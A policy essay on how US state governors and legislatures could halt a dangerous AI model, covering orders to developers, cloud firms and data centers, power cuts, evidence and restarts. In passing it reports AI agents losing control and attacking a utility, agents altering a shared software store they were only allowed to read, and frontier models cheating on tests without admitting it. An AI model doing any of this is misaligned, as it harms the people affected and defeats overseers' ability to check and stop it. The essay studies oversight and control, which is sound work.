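The physical part of a shutdown is simple as long as the AI has stayed inside data centers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call it "relatively technically straightforward". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI development. They graded the tools a halt might need and found no technological obstacle to inspecting data centers or restricting activity at a whole site.

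Developers have also shown they can stop quickly. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply with the federal directive of June 2026, and it withdrew two models from everyone. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. Perez reports that OpenAI moved Astra to isolated test environments and paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules, but continued developing the model.

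Many restaurants that closed in 2020 never reopened, but an AI developer could resume training close to where it stopped, because engineers regularly save copies of a model during training. The developer would still lose time and pay for idle chips during the pause.

A halt order would probably work better than the closure orders did if the training run were in a known building and the developer were willing to obey. Much of that advantage disappears once training ends. Barnett points out that a model trained on 100,000 chips can run on a few, and that the files for the leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If thieves copied a model or its developer published it, officials would again face many small targets, as they did with shops. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal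 computers. They suggest researching approaches such as switching off parts of the electrical grid.

### An order to the developer

A shop serves customers on its premises, so a governor who closes it stops its business there. The San Francisco developer whose agents are attacking a Central Valley utility, by contrast, runs its model on rented cloud servers in California, Oregon and Texas. California's governor orders it to stop running the model on all of them, including those outside the state.

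If the developer obeys, the servers' location hardly matters. Its engineers can shut down the model in every state from their desks.

If an AI developer in San Francisco refuses California's order to halt, state police can arrest its executives but can't enter the Texas data center it uses. The state would do better to ask a judge for an injunction, because a court with authority over a company can order it to act in other states and punish it for refusing. The governor could also order the cloud company that runs the data center to close the developer's account. The cloud company would have less reason to fight than the developer, although it might worry about breaking its contract.

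Even a developer willing to comply might not control every copy of its model. Cloud companies sometimes sell access to a developer's model under their own contracts, and Anthropic showed in court that it could not shut down Claude once the military had deployed it. A governor would need to know where the copies were before deciding whom to order to halt them.

Agents are harder to stop than chatbots because they consist of more than a model. A separate program sends the model's instructions to other computers, and it often runs on a different company's servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent:

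- the model itself
- the connections to outside tools and services
- the server running the agent's program
- the servers running the model
- the chips
- the power supply

Stopping an agent at only one of these places may leave part of it working. If the developer stops the model from answering, other computers may still carry out instructions the model has already sent. If a customer shuts down the program, someone can restart it elsewhere. Stopping the agent at any of these places also doesn't recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a changed file. A seventh place became apparent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change.

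California's governor might therefore have to send orders to the developer, the cloud company and the customers running the agents, all at about the same time.

### An order to a data center

Suppose Virginia's governor orders a data center to close. Its owner rents space, power and cooling to many tenants, including the AI developer and a group of hospitals that keeps its patient records there.

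The hospitals could lose access to those records immediately, unless they had a working copy at another site. The developer might lose very little, because large online services usually run in several places and send users elsewhere when one fails. The model could keep running in Ohio. Closing a building is a good way to stop a training run, which needs thousands of chips working together, but it may not stop a model already in use.

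The governor could avoid most of the harm to other tenants by naming the developer in the order. A data center's owner can usually cut power or network connections to one tenant's equipment, and a cloud company can close one customer's account. Neither can easily tell the developer's own customers apart, so if some hospitals use the dangerous model itself, only the developer can keep serving them while cutting off everyone else. In 2020 officials avoided these problems by exempting data centers.

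Some customers could switch to another company's model within minutes. That would reduce the harm from a halt, but also the benefit if the other model was just as dangerous. A hospital that had built its software around one model might need weeks to change. Stopping an AI agent partway through a job can also cause trouble, for example if it has updated only half of a hospital's medication records.

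### Cutting the electricity

If the developer and the data center refused to cooperate, the governor could try to cut off the data center's power. Texas law requires equipment for disconnecting large electricity users, although legislators wrote the law to protect the grid.

During a winter storm in February 2021, millions of Texas households lost electricity while nearby industrial plants kept running, according to Utility Dive. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires utilities to be able to cut off very large users during firm load shed, when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider collapse. The rule applies to customers connected after 2025, who must have any necessary equipment installed before they connect. It exempts some critical industrial plants and natural gas facilities.

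Under another part of the law, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, can have utilities tell large users with substantial backup generation to switch to that generation or use less power. ERCOT can do this only after it has tried nearly all its other options, and only for new or expanded connections of 75 megawatts or more.

In July 2026, Texas regulators ruled that a planned 260-megawatt AI data center, which would share a grid connection with a wind farm, must disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, according to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (White & Case, 2026). The developer, Crusoe, objected that shutting down that fast could damage servers and lose data. The regulators treated this as a business risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. The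 order could become a template for similar projects, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026).

The Texas law provides equipment that a governor could find useful, but no new authority to use it against a dangerous model. The law applies when electricity is short, and ERCOT, the grid operator, gives the instructions. A governor would have to use the emergency statute to order the utility to act.

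Texas Governor Greg Abbott has shown that he can influence the state grid's managers without an emergency order. In August 2026 he told them to audit every data center waiting for a connection, and ERCOT, the grid operator, postponed the next stage of its approval process. At the time, developers were seeking 474 gigawatts of connections (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Abbott's audit covered proposed data centers, so it did not shut down any computers.

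Cutting grid power might not stop the computers either. Data centers can switch to backup generators within milliseconds, and the law expressly allows large users to run on generators when ERCOT asks for relief. The wider site in the July case will also have 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines. Officials would also have to shut down the generators or cut off their fuel.

Suddenly disconnecting a data center could also cause a blackout. Generators must match demand from moment to moment, and some data centers use more than 1,000 megawatts. In *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026), an executive warned that losing 2,600 megawatts at once in West Texas could "take down the whole region". Texas regulators now require many data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. A governor could lower the risk of a blackout by ordering a data center to cut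 its power use gradually, but this would give the developer time to move its work elsewhere.

A power cut is a last resort because it would affect every tenant without adequate backup, and Perez warns that it could destroy the logs investigators need to work out what happened.

### Who has the evidence?

In 2020 health departments published counts of infections and deaths, and judges could cite them. The businesses that had to close did not control those figures.

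An AI developer holds most of the evidence that might justify halting its own model. OpenAI, for example, had publicly disclosed fewer than half of the losses of control it reported to California's attorney general. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from. So even a governor who had learned of the attack immediately would not have known which company to halt.

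The comparison also breaks down because an AI incident can unfold faster than an epidemic. An epidemic grows over weeks, so a closure order that came a few days late could still prevent many infections. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, so an order to halt AI that came equally late might have come after the attack ended.

Test results can also mislead officials, because an AI model may cheat on a test, while a virus doesn't change its behavior when someone counts cases. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat and that none reliably admitted it.

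However, evidence about AI can be much more detailed than evidence about the virus once someone outside the company sees it. Independent investigators found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and they determined how many of the agents had joined the attack. No health department could trace infections that precisely, and officials in 2020 often had to guess which kinds of business were spreading the virus. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to mandatory reporting or government testing of models, but a governor would still have difficulty getting the evidence in time.

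### What has stopped AI systems so far?

The incident study by Perez, which found that nobody stopped most harmful AI systems, also shows what stopped the others. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified 1,400 incidents according to fixed instructions, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules written in advance. Perez also removed cases in which AI played only a minor part. In the 241 remaining incidents that ended in a stop, these were the causes:

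| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company's or another private institution's decision | 76 |
| An order from an agency or other executive official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff in the system | 32 |

Government agencies can stop AI systems, but in some of the clearest examples the agency already regulated the product. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. No state agency licenses frontier models this way.

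In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that one was possible but that the necessary legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. Most of the legal gaps involved harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, for which a halt order would be a strange remedy, so they are not a strong argument for giving governors more power. Under Perez's instructions, harm from deepfakes also counted as a legal gap, although someone could reasonably blame the lack of technology for screening them out.

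For systems that acted on their own, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in 5. Only six of the 30 technical cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents like OpenAI's, whose attack came after the study's data ended.

The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The database also misses many quietly prevented harms, and Perez did not count a product withdrawn after the harm was complete as a stop, so the true share of dangerous systems that are stopped could be much higher than 20%.

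Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding requirements for some kind of stop. The only American one of the seven is a California law on labeling AI-generated content. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer include the label, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours. Laws in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the forty covers servers, chips or the power supply.

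A general emergency statute, which that survey does not cover, could fill some of the gaps. Under California's statute, the governor could use the state's police power against servers, chips and power lines anywhere in the emergency area. But the statute contains no plan for stopping an AI system, so officials would have to decide under pressure what to switch off first and which records to save.

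### When could the AI restart?

In 2020 California could let one kind of business reopen, track the number of infections and close it again if infections rose, but there is no equivalent number to track when easing an AI halt.

If the governor acted because of a specific flaw, the developer could restart after fixing it. Anthropic's Fable returned less than three weeks after the federal directive, once the company had trained a filter that blocked the known way around its safeguards. If a developer had lost control of its agents, nobody could prove so quickly that it wouldn't happen again. An outside group could repeat a failed test, but a model that cheats on tests might pass without being any safer.

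Inspectors could verify a complete halt fairly easily by checking that the equipment had no power. A partial halt would do less harm to customers but would be much harder to verify. When Pennsylvania allowed bicycle shops to repair bikes but not sell them, an inspector could see which a shop was doing. It is harder to see whether a data center is answering hospitals' questions or secretly training a new model. Barnett and colleagues think that there are no working prototypes of software for policing particular AI tasks.

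A long halt would also become somewhat less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments that wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months would therefore probably have to restrict research as well as chips. A governor has little power over research in other states, and restricting it within the state would raise free speech problems. A state halt order is better suited to stopping an attack or allowing a few weeks of testing than to a long halt.

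### Could legislatures matter more than governors?

*In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) argues that scholars have focused too much on governors. Many states weakened their governors' powers after COVID-19, and legislatures gained authority over the worst emergencies. Frazier expects AI to make such emergencies more likely.

The article focuses on "continuity of government" clauses, which 35 state constitutions contain. States based them on a template the federal government promoted during the Cold War. The clauses let legislatures replace missing officials and take other steps to keep the government working after a disaster. Legislatures have rarely used them, so courts have not settled what triggers them or how much they allow. An essay in The Fulcrum suggests that legislatures probably decide when such an emergency exists, although the voters who approved the clauses were thinking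 of nuclear war.

In many states, the continuity-of-government clauses would not apply to an AI accident. The State of Ohio's *Continuity of government operations in emergencies caused by enemy attack* (1961) covers only the emergencies named in its title. The Michigan Legislature's *Continuity of government in emergencies* (1963) requires an enemy attack on the United States. California's and Texas's constitutions also refer to war or enemy attack. A foreign military's use of AI to attack a state might meet these conditions, but a San Francisco company's loss of control over its AI agents would not.

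Some states have broader clauses. The New York State Senate's *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency* includes "disasters (natural or otherwise)", and the Louisiana Legislature's *Continuity of Government* refers simply to "periods of emergency". But the powers still have to be used to keep the government running. An AI attack that disabled the state's courts, payment systems and police networks could justify using them, but an attack on a private electric utility probably could not if the government could still function.

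A legislature usually doesn't need such a clause to halt AI, because it can pass an ordinary law under the state's police power. New York's clause applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the state constitution, so it might let legislators skip procedures that would delay a bill. That would help only if they could meet, and many legislatures are out of session for much of the year.

Frazier is right that legislatures gained power after 2020, but that power matters less at the start of an AI emergency. California's governor kept the full police power, and most of the new limits in other states apply only after several weeks. New York's legislature took days to give Andrew Cuomo broad powers in March 2020. That was fast for a legislature, but agents like OpenAI's could finish an attack in that time.

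The legislature would matter more than the governor in New York, where the governor can't order a private company to stop, and in Virginia if a halt had to last more than 45 days. Legislators in both states could pass ordinary laws without using a continuity clause.
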